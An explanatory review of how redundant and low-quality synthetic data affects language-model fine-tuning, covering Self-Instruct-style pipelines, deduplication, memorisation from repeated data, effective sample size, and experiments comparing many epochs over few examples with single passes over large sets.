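# Redundant and Low-Quality Synthetic Data in Language Model Fine-Tuning: Harm, Filtering and How to Test It

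## What is synthetic fine-tuning data, and when is it redundant or low in quality?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of prompts and desired responses. Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a model to continue a document, and fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and carries out instructions. Writing these pairs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers now get much of their fine-tuning data from other models. Synthetic data means training examples in which a model wrote the prompt, the response or both. The model that writes the responses is called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student.

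Developers can produce more synthetic data than anyone can read. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's paper on an open model, reports more than 18 million fine-tuning examples. Such collections tend to contain repeats and mistakes, so developers filter them automatically before training. Experiments have given conflicting results on how much harm the repeats and mistakes do and how much the filters help, partly because researchers use "redundant" and "low-quality" to mean quite different things.

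### How fine-tuning works

A fine-tuning example might pair the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" with the response "About six minutes, then cool it in cold water." The training software cuts both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the response the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the response tokens and $\theta$ for the parameters. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is then

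$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the student gave it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the student gave it probability 0.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) averages this sum over the response's tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain sum, which gives long responses more weight. Both leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the student uses them as context but is not trained to produce them.

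*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest form of synthetic fine-tuning, in which developers keep the prompts of an existing dataset, replace its answers with the teacher's, and train the student on those as the correct answers. The loss formula does not depend on whether a response is true, so the student trains on the teacher's mistakes in the same way as on its correct answers.

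An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the update budget is the total number of parameter updates in a run. The update budget equals the number of epochs times the number of unique examples, divided by the batch size (the number of examples used in each update). In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, which used a batch size of one, 51,200 updates could mean one epoch over 51,200 examples or 16 epochs over 3,200. A filter that removes half of a dataset therefore also halves the number of updates, unless the developer doubles the epochs.

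### Self-Instruct, the model case

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) built a pipeline that many later ones adapt. They started with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one instruction and one worked example. They then used GPT-3, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, to generate everything else.

GPT-3 first wrote instructions. Each request gave it a numbered list of eight existing instructions to continue, six from the human seeds and two from its own earlier output. It then identified which new instructions described classification tasks, meaning tasks with a small, fixed set of possible answers. For other tasks, it wrote an input and then an output. For classification tasks, it wrote the label first and then an input to fit it, because writing the input first gave lopsided data. For example, when the task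 was to detect grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences.

In the last step, the researchers filtered the data. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity (a measure of shared wording) to every instruction already there was below 0.7. They also dropped instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", which suggested tasks a text model could not do. They removed identical instances, instances that gave different outputs for the same input, instructions of extreme length, and outputs that merely repeated the input. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost about $600 to produce.

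The researchers then checked what they had. They drew 200 instructions at random, with one instance each, and one of them judged every part:

| Question | Share judged "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all parts valid? | 54% |

So nearly half of the examples had at least one flaw, even after filtering. A sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and an author was the only judge. The pattern is still plausible, because the filters test only wording and form, not whether the output is right, and the outputs were the weakest part. In one example, the instruction was "What is your salary?" and the output was a fragment of Python code that returns a salary variable. In another, the task was to find which of six candidates earned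 the most, and the output was "Highest salary".

Even so, two epochs of training on this data raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the flawed examples were still useful because they were in the right format or partly correct. They also had a stronger model, a later version of InstructGPT, rewrite every output while keeping the instructions and inputs the same. GPT-3 trained on the rewritten data did 10% better in human evaluation. This is decent evidence that the poor outputs had hurt performance, but a stronger model's answers also differ in style and length, and the experiment cannot separate those effects from correctness.

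### How generation has changed

Newer pipelines have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it writes an example, and many check the answer afterwards. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the model analyses two seed questions, plans and writes a new one of similar difficulty, and solves it step by step to produce a target answer. The model then attempts the new question several times from scratch, and the researchers discard the question if the most common answer differs from the target. Of 5,000 questions, 2,926 survived. Some of the discarded questions had wrong targets and others were probably just too hard for the model, but the check doesn't separate the two groups.

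Open-ended prompts have no target to compare with, so a reward model (a model trained to score responses) rates several responses to each prompt, and the lowest rating becomes the prompt's score. Yu and colleagues used their data for reinforcement learning and preference training, not for SFT, but SFT pipelines now include much the same steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a fine-tuning set of about 2.27 million examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The main teachers were two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For one large set of programming problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the developers kept those that passed automatically generated tests.

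Such checks can remove much of a teacher model's output. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, checks on the structure, the answer and the value of the reasoning left 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 candidate reasoning examples, or 58%.

It is harder to say how clean the finished datasets are. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to grade two large open datasets, Tulu-3-SFT-Mix and SmolTalk. The model rated more than 80% of the prompts in each as good or excellent and about 10% as poor or very poor. These figures are not comparable with Self-Instruct's 54%, because they measure how clear and complete the prompts are, where Self-Instruct was already strong, and because a model assigned the ratings.

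### Five things called redundancy

Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, defines redundancy as similarity between pairs of examples and distinguishes it from diversity, the breadth of the whole set. A dataset can cover hundreds of topics and still hold many duplicates within each, or cover one narrow topic without any. In discussions of fine-tuning, "redundancy" has a broader meaning than Wu's and covers at least five situations. The invented cases below all start from the egg example above.

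| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same prompt and response appear twice, character for character. |
| Near-duplicate | The second prompt reads "How long should I boil an egg to get a soft yolk?", with the same response. |
| Semantic duplicate | "My kids dip toast in their eggs. What do I set the timer to?" "Six minutes, then straight under the cold tap." |
| Several answers to one prompt | The original prompt appears again with another method: "Steam it for seven minutes with the lid on." |
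| Repeated epochs | The dataset holds the pair once, and training passes over it three times. |

Software can find exact duplicates with little computation by comparing short fingerprints of the texts. Finding near-duplicates takes more computation, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that developers often look for them in a second step.

Semantic duplicates have no sharp boundary. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that whether two texts are duplicates depends on the model as well as the data. They compared the parameter changes that a document and its translation would each cause, and found that the changes had little in common in weak models but pointed in similar directions in more capable ones. The same dataset can therefore be more redundant for a strong student model than for a weak one. They used web pages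 of the sort found in pretraining data, so the size of the effect in fine-tuning is an open question.

Fine-tuning datasets often include several answers to one prompt on purpose. The mathematics portion of the *Olmo 3* data keeps the 16-fold repetition of prompts from an earlier dataset, so roughly 753,000 examples cover about 50,000 problems. A filter that compares prompts would delete almost all of these examples, while one that compares full responses might delete very few. Anyone who reports a deduplication result therefore needs to say which text the filter compared.

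Repeated epochs are part of the training run, so filtering the dataset cannot remove them. A second epoch and a second copy both show the student model the same pair again, but an extra epoch repeats every example equally, while duplicates in the file give some examples more weight than others. However, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* points out that near-duplicates can help when they happen to cluster around valuable examples.

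### Four kinds of low quality

There is no agreed definition of data quality either. According to Wu, some researchers include diversity, though nearly all of them mainly mean that the data is correct and clean. It is useful to distinguish four faults because they need different remedies.

A wrong answer is fluent and complete but false, such as "Boil it for twenty-five minutes and the yolk will stay runny." To catch it, a filter needs a known answer, a test to run, or a judge with expertise in the subject. Malformed or cut-off text is much easier to detect. A response that ends "Lower the egg into the water with a spoon, and after" has no final punctuation and probably ran into a length limit. Looping text is also malformed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* removed reasoning that repeated the same word sequences, having found this to be a strong sign of a bad example. Such repetition within one response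 is separate from redundancy between examples.

Irrelevant text may be accurate and well formed, but it does not answer the prompt: "Hens lay eggs all year round, and people have cooked with them for thousands of years." Judging relevance means reading the prompt and response together. The prompt itself can also be poor. Djuhera and colleagues found that in single-turn conversations, unclear prompts tended to have worse responses.

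Synthetic data can be low in quality because the teacher model that wrote it is weak, and this may not show in any single example. A small model might give "six minutes" as the boiling time for a hen's egg, a goose egg and an ostrich egg. Each response is tidy and the first is correct, but a model trained on all three would learn that size makes no difference. Researchers can isolate the effect of a weak teacher by giving the same prompts to a weaker and a stronger one. Kopiczko and colleagues did this with mathematics problems and two models from the same family, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

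### Filters and ablations

There are three types of filter. A rule-based filter applies a fixed test to each example, such as a length limit, a format check or a list of banned phrases. A similarity filter compares examples with one another and drops those that are too similar, as Self-Instruct did with its 0.7 threshold. A model-based filter uses a model to assess each example. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lists several measures for this, including a judge's score, a reward model's rating and perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Developers usually apply the types in sequence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical sequence that starts by removing near-duplicates, then checks perplexity and format, and ends with a judge or reward model.

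With so many steps, researchers cannot tell from a good final model which ones helped. To find out, they run an ablation, in which they remove or change one component, keep everything else the same, and train again. In one ablation, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 synthetic questions with target answers that the teacher had written directly, and it averaged 42.7% on four mathematics and science tests. The average was 49.5% when they used 5,000 questions written in the same way but with targets that the teacher had reasoned out step by step.

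Ablations of filters are harder to interpret, because a filter changes the size of the dataset as well as its content. When the same researchers applied their answer check to questions from the full method, the average rose from 53.0% to 57.2%, but the training set also shrank from 5,000 examples to 2,926. The usual control is a size-matched random baseline, which here would be a model trained on 2,926 questions picked at random from the original 5,000. The smaller size is unlikely to have caused the gain, since training on 10,000 checked questions raised the average further, to 58.7%.

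## Why might repeated information weaken training?

Repeated examples take up a larger share of the training loss, so a model may learn other examples less well. It may also memorise the repeated examples word for word, which uses capacity it could have used to learn from new text. A repeat adds less information than a new example, so a large dataset with many repeats may be little more useful than a small one. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from pretraining, where researchers have trained hundreds of models on controlled amounts of repeated text.

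### Extra weight

Training reduces the average loss over the dataset. Suppose a dataset of $n$ examples contains the distinct examples $u_1, u_2, \dots$, with $m_j$ copies of $u_j$, and write $L(u_j)$ for the loss on one copy. The average loss is then

$$\sum_j \frac{m_j}{n}\, L(u_j)$$

An example that appears ten times in the training data has ten times the weight of one that appears once. Developers sometimes copy their best data on purpose to give it more weight, but when software collects or generates the data, the weights are usually accidental.

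*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found a 61-word passage about wedding designs that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a large set of web pages used for pretraining. Across the four datasets examined, the share of training examples with a near-duplicate ranged from 0.4% (English Wikipedia) to 13.6% (news articles).

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate pages, and one on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model wrote 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one epoch, 1.9% of the first model's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from C4, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two models.

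Models trained on the smaller, deduplicated datasets predicted new text at least as well as the model trained without deduplication, and in some tests their perplexity was up to 10% lower. The exception was test pages with near-duplicates in C4, which the model trained without deduplication predicted better because it had already trained on almost the same text. A test set that overlaps with the training data can therefore make duplicates look useful.

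### Memorisation

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) measured how much memorisation harms language models. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text used once, and 10% came from a small pool repeated many times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of 0.1% of the tokens repeated 100 times, which raised its loss on new text almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters. A larger pool repeated a few times did much less damage, as did a tiny pool repeated very many times.

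They suggest an explanation with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, a model with 400 million has about 2.2, and text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of zero. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated 10% and, as a result, does no better than the smaller one on everything else. Its average training loss is then

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

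This is slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation even though the model gets worse at new text. With few repeats, the model does not see the pool often enough to memorise it. A tiny pool is easy to memorise but takes up little of the model's capacity. The damage should therefore peak between these two extremes, as it did.

Repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed the prediction of ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues tested how well models predicted a paragraph that appeared 11 times in a row, which a model can do by copying from earlier in the text. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same repeats did no more harm than a 15% reduction in model size. The researchers also found damage to induction heads, the parts of a network that find an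 earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it.

All of these models trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the large ones and far too much for the small ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with 34 to 344 million parameters, with the amount of text in proportion to model size. They again found that loss peaked, at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. The highest loss in each series of runs was only 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats. However, loss falls slowly as compute grows, so it takes a lot of compute to make up for even a small increase. In the worst case, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repeats on two-thirds of the compute. That figure is approximate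 because it depends on a curve fitted to six runs. The peak itself is more certain. The researchers also found one in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, which suggests that it does not depend on the design of language models.

Copies need not be exact for a model to memorise them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token sequences in 100 books and further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch. They then tested whether the model's loss could distinguish planted sequences from similar ones it had never seen. Their score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection:

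| What the researchers planted | Detection score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, with 4 tokens changed in all but the original | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, with 32 tokens changed in all but the original | 0.68 |

Changing a few words therefore did little to prevent memorisation, so a filter that removes only exact duplicates will leave much of the problem in place. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models memorise less after deduplication, but notes that no practical method finds every duplicate.

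### Repeating the whole dataset

A few extra epochs over a whole dataset do little harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh data that repeated data is worth:

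$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant they estimated at about 15. With that value, four epochs are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. More repetition can't raise the total above about 16 epochs of fresh data.

In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful, although in practice the loss eventually rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for overfitting, which means learning the training data so closely that performance on new text suffers. In its simplest form, the penalty is $P \cdot R \cdot N/U$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore does more harm when the model is large or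 the dataset is small. This simple version fitted the results of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did. In a more detailed version, each extra epoch did more damage than the last.

The size of the penalty also depends on the training settings. Strong weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, reduced $P$ by about 70%. Repeating data can even be better than using worse data. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, training for up to ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset can work better than training for one epoch on the unfiltered dataset, which is ten times larger, if developers adjust the training settings.

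### Semantic duplicates and stronger models

All these experiments repeated the same or nearly the same words. Kazdan and colleagues instead studied texts that share a meaning but differ in wording. They base their claim that stronger models find more duplicates in the same data on three sets of experiments.

The first compared gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. The researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and made six altered versions of each: one with 5% of the characters replaced, one with 5% of the words deleted, one with every other letter capitalised, and translations into Chinese, French and German. They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and each altered version, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They used pairs of unrelated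 English pages as the baseline.

Only the more capable models showed a clear similarity between the two gradients. In weaker models, the gradient depended mostly on surface features such as the language or the capital letters, so for several of the alterations the two gradients were no more similar than those of unrelated pages. The similarity also grew during training and appeared after fewer steps in larger models. This is good evidence that a translation comes to act more like a copy as models improve, though the test covered only a single update and not the result of training on both texts.

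Kazdan and colleagues then looked at how common such duplicates are. They used a small model to turn about 190 million web pages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and found each page's nearest neighbour within its sample. Nearest neighbours get closer as a sample grows, and if the pages were evenly spread, the average distance between them would shrink along a predictable curve. The measured distances roughly followed this curve up to about a million pages, but beyond ten million they shrank much faster, even though the collection had already been deduplicated.

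For a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the gaps departed from the curve at a sample size about ten times smaller. This suggests that the synthetic text was less varied, but it is only one corpus, and the embeddings may partly reflect a shared style even where the documents contain different information.

The third set of experiments tested the effect on training. The researchers built pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique web pages and drew pages from them at random, with repeats, to train models with 34 to 344 million parameters. The smallest models did about as well with a small pool as with practically unlimited data. Larger models did increasingly worse with a small pool, so a developer who tested a limited dataset only on small models would have underestimated the harm.

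These runs are weaker evidence for the claim about meaning. Training models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates was too expensive, so the researchers used exact repeats as a stand-in. Larger models also drew more pages from each pool, so the largest trained on each page about ten times as often as the smallest. The extra repeats could explain much of its larger loss.

### Effective sample size

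Kazdan and colleagues also derive a formula for how many independent examples a redundant dataset is worth. Suppose a developer draws $n$ examples at random from $K$ equally common meanings. At a given point in training, let $h_i$ be the gradient of example $i$ minus the average gradient of all possible examples, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of $h_i$.

The derivation assumes that the inner product of two different examples' $h$ vectors averages $\rho\sigma^2$ if the examples have the same meaning and zero if they don't. The number $\rho$ (rho) therefore measures how similar the gradients of semantic duplicates are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

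The noise in the dataset's average gradient is its expected squared distance from the true average. To calculate it, add up the inner products of all pairs and divide by $n^2$. Each of the $n$ examples paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$. There are also $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of different examples, and each has a $1/K$ chance of sharing a meaning, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{K}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\rho(n-1)}{K}\right)$$

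With independent examples, the noise would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent examples that would give the same noise as the redundant dataset:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(n-1)/K}$$

As $n$ grows, this number levels off at $K/\rho$. Take a dataset of 50,000 examples that cover 5,000 meanings, with two values of $\rho$ chosen for illustration:

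| $\rho$ | $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 50,000 examples | $n_{\text{eff}}$ for 100,000 examples | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 25,000 | about 33,300 | 50,000 |
| 0.5 | about 8,300 | about 9,100 | 10,000 |

At $\rho = 0.5$, another 50,000 examples covering the same meanings are equivalent to only about 800 independent ones. The gradient tests suggest that $\rho$ rises as models improve.

However, the formula does not imply that removing duplicates helps. Under the same assumptions, keeping one example for each meaning would leave 5,000 effective examples, fewer than the 8,300 in the full set. The redundant examples still help a little, but they waste compute, since 50,000 examples with different meanings would help far more. For the redundant examples to make a model worse than it would be without them, there must be another problem, such as memorisation or a badly unbalanced dataset.

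A more general version of the formula accounts for imbalance by replacing $K$ with $1/\sum_z w_z^2$, where $w_z$ is the share of the data with meaning $z$. If a single meaning makes up a tenth of the dataset, this number is at most 100, even if every other example is unique.

Nobody knows $K$ for a real dataset. Kazdan and colleagues estimated it from the average similarity between nearest neighbours and used the estimate to calculate the loss of their models. The average error was 0.90%, compared with 0.77% when they used the true pool size. But the duplicates in these runs were exact copies, which are much easier to recognise in embeddings than paraphrases are. Exact copies also have identical gradients in any model, so the runs could not test whether $\rho$ rises with capability.

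### Why fine-tuning may be different

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets and fall well outside the range of these experiments. A model with 7 billion parameters and a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens has 700 parameters for every unique token. In Lovelace and colleagues' main experiments, this ratio could not exceed about 20. If their penalty applied unchanged to fine-tuning, even a second epoch would be very harmful. Yet two epochs of training on Self-Instruct data greatly improved GPT-3, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating a small set of reasoning examples can beat adding new ones.

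One likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, whereas nearly all the models in the pretraining studies started from random parameters. A pretrained model has already learned the language and many facts, and may need only a few thousand independent examples to learn a format or a way of reasoning. A low limit on the effective sample size would then matter little. However, the gradient tests suggest that a trained model is more sensitive to shared meaning, so $\rho$ may be high from the first step of fine-tuning. The pretraining results do not show which effect is larger.

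Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned some of their models on Python code without repeats. Repetition in pretraining had reduced the effective size of one 800-million-parameter model at least tenfold. After fine-tuning, it performed like a model only 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch. Much of the damage was therefore reversible, but the experiment did not test repeats in the fine-tuning data itself.

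Exact repeats are also a poor stand-in for the redundancy in synthetic fine-tuning data, where a teacher often answers similar prompts in different words. A student cannot memorise ten paraphrases as a single string, and the variety may help it recognise the same question in a new form. Most of the pretraining studies also measured loss on new text, while developers judge fine-tuned models by task performance. Hernandez and colleagues caution that a model can overfit, as measured by loss on new text, without getting worse at tasks.

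## Does redundancy in fine-tuning data lower performance?

The effect depends on the kind of redundancy and on what else changes with it. Models trained many times on a small set of long reasoning examples have done far better than models trained once on a large set. On shorter business tasks, extra epochs have brought smaller gains, and some models have become worse at following instructions. Models trained on narrow datasets tend to do a little worse than models trained on broad ones of the same size. Researchers know least about the effect of near-duplicates, even though many filters remove them.

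### Adding, replacing and repeating

Suppose a developer has 10,000 distinct examples and wants to know whether redundancy matters. Three experiments could help, and each answers a different question:

| Experiment | Comparison | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The 10,000 examples, against the same examples plus a paraphrase of each | Should a developer who already has the paraphrases delete them? |
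| Replacing | The 10,000 examples, against 5,000 of them plus a paraphrase of each | Is a distinct example worth more than a redundant one? |
| Repeating | One epoch over the 10,000 examples, against ten epochs over 1,000 of them | Should a fixed amount of training go to new examples or to further passes? |

Adding paraphrases also adds training updates, unless the developer reduces the number of epochs, so a better score may come from longer training. A worse score may come from the larger dataset rather than from redundancy, because adding distinct examples can also lower scores. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), the scores of Llama 3 models on factual questions rose as the fine-tuning set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then often fell as it grew further. An experiment that adds paraphrases therefore needs another run that adds 10,000 new distinct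 examples instead, to separate the effect of redundancy from the effect of size.

Replacing distinct examples with redundant ones keeps the dataset size and the number of updates the same, so it is the cleanest test of redundancy. The result still depends on which distinct examples the researchers remove.

Training for an extra epoch is like adding an exact copy of every example to the dataset. Because this repeats all examples equally, experiments that vary the number of epochs are little evidence of how paraphrases affect performance, or of what happens when one question appears 500 times and most others appear once.

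### Many epochs on a few reasoning examples

The strongest evidence on repetition comes from Kopiczko and colleagues. They fine-tuned pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, without prior instruction tuning, on long chains of thought from the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set. The examples covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. They dropped examples longer than 10,000 tokens and drew random subsets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones. They trained a separate model for every combination of subset and number of epochs that needed no more than 51,200 updates.

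They tested the models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The models could use up to 30,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for runs with exactly 51,200 updates:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
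| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well when trained for 32 epochs on 1,600 examples as when trained for one epoch on 51,200. The repeated data had an effective sample size of at most 1,600 independent examples, so a shortage of independent examples can't explain why the one-epoch model did worse.

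Olmo3-7B stopped improving after about 16 epochs, while the two Qwen models improved and then got worse. Runs with more epochs used fewer examples, so the table can't show whether too much repetition or too little data caused the decline. Even so, all three models did better with 128 epochs over 400 examples than with one epoch over 51,200.

If anything, the comparison favored the one-epoch runs. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned each model's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for one epoch over 51,200 examples, then used that value for all of the model's runs. They trained with a single random seed, and AIME is a noisy test because it has only 30 problems a year, but a difference of more than 20 points across three tests is too large to be chance.

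### Memorisation and unfinished answers

To measure memorisation, Kopiczko and colleagues calculated how often the model's most likely next token matched the training response. For Olmo3-7B, this share rose from 76% after one epoch to 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. The share depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples. Test scores stopped improving at about the point where the model had memorised its training data, so the researchers suggest adding epochs until the match is nearly perfect. Qwen3-4B scored highest at a 96% match, so waiting for exactly 100% would be unwise.

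The models solved more problems even though their loss on held-out examples rose substantially, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Hernandez and colleagues had warned that loss and task performance can diverge in this way.

Much of the improvement came from finishing more answers. Averaged over the tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch over 51,200 examples, compared with 89% after 32 epochs over 1,600. The unfinished answers reached the 30,000-token limit, usually without a final answer, and counted as wrong. On GPQA, the one-epoch model scored 11.5%, less than half of what random guessing would give.

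A separate count for GPQA shows how much this matters:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Answers finished | Correct, among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 41% |

If the one-epoch model had finished all its answers and kept its 43% accuracy, it would have done as well as the model trained for 16 epochs. But it may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case there was some improvement in reasoning even though accuracy stayed flat. The count also leaves out AIME, where repetition may have helped in other ways.

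It is less clear why repetition taught the models to end their responses. Each update used one complete response, so every run in the comparison trained on the end of a response 51,200 times. Kopiczko and colleagues present the effect as an open problem. They suggest that repeated training draws out abilities the pretrained model already had and makes it more confident in its own way of reasoning. In support, they report that the models' predictions became more certain with more epochs, even on held-out examples where they were less accurate. But the suggestion does not explain why 51,200 different demonstrations would draw out those abilities less well than 1,600 repeated ones.

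The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to check whether training on so few examples had damaged the models' general knowledge. Training for many epochs on 200 examples lowered the score less than the same number of updates on distinct examples did. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so unfinished answers could not distort this result.

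### Weak teachers and wrong answers

The researchers then asked whether the benefit of repetition depends on good data. They trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics solutions by their two teachers, Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. These are its average scores on the same three tests:

| Training run | 0.6B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 examples, 1 epoch | 2.2% | 10.6% |
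| 400 examples, 16 epochs | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 25,600 examples, 1 epoch | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| 1,600 examples, 16 epochs | 20.8% | 35.5% |

Repetition helped with both teachers. The table also shows that new examples helped. At 16 epochs each, going from 400 to 1,600 examples by the stronger teacher raised the score by 9.4 points. New examples did less than extra epochs only when the number of updates was fixed, so more of one meant less of the other.

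With the weaker teacher, four times as many examples added 0.2 points. Kopiczko and colleagues argue that more data from a weak teacher makes the student worse. They note that the highest share of problems solved in at least one attempt fell from 54.0% with 6,400 updates to 49.5% with 25,600. But the best average accuracy fell only from 21.6% to 20.8%, so the evidence of harm is weak, though it is much clearer that the extra data was wasted.

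The researchers then split the stronger teacher's solutions by whether the final answer was correct and trained models on each group. With 400 examples and 16 epochs, models trained on wrong solutions scored higher than those trained on correct ones on GPQA (29.3% vs. 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% vs. 37.3%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% vs. 34.2%).

These differences are too small to show that wrong solutions are better. The paper gives Olmo3-7B, trained for four epochs on 12,800 examples, a GPQA score of 20.2% in one place and 28.2% in another, so even a six-point gap is weak evidence. But the wrong solutions did no visible harm either. One reason the researchers suggest is that a teacher mostly fails on harder problems, so its wrong solutions may contain more demanding reasoning. A fairer test would compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems. A solution with a wrong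 final answer can also contain many correct steps, and the student trains on those too.

### When extra epochs do harm

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They work at Baseten, which trains and runs models for customers, and used four customer datasets, called support, leasing, security and docs. The data was synthetic. A model drafted each response, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed.

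They trained models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs, with a separate run for each. Most runs used Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Some runs updated all the parameters, and others used LoRA, which needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

In every case, the loss on held-out examples was lowest by about two epochs and then rose. By eight epochs it was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. But the quality of the responses did not fall as the loss rose. A model judge, using the same criteria as the evaluator that had shaped the data, rated the models after eight epochs as good as or better than earlier in training.

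A developer who tested only the customer's task would have missed the harm, which appeared on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. IFEval scores fell as the number of epochs rose in about half of the cases. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B with full fine-tuning on the support data scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the untuned model.

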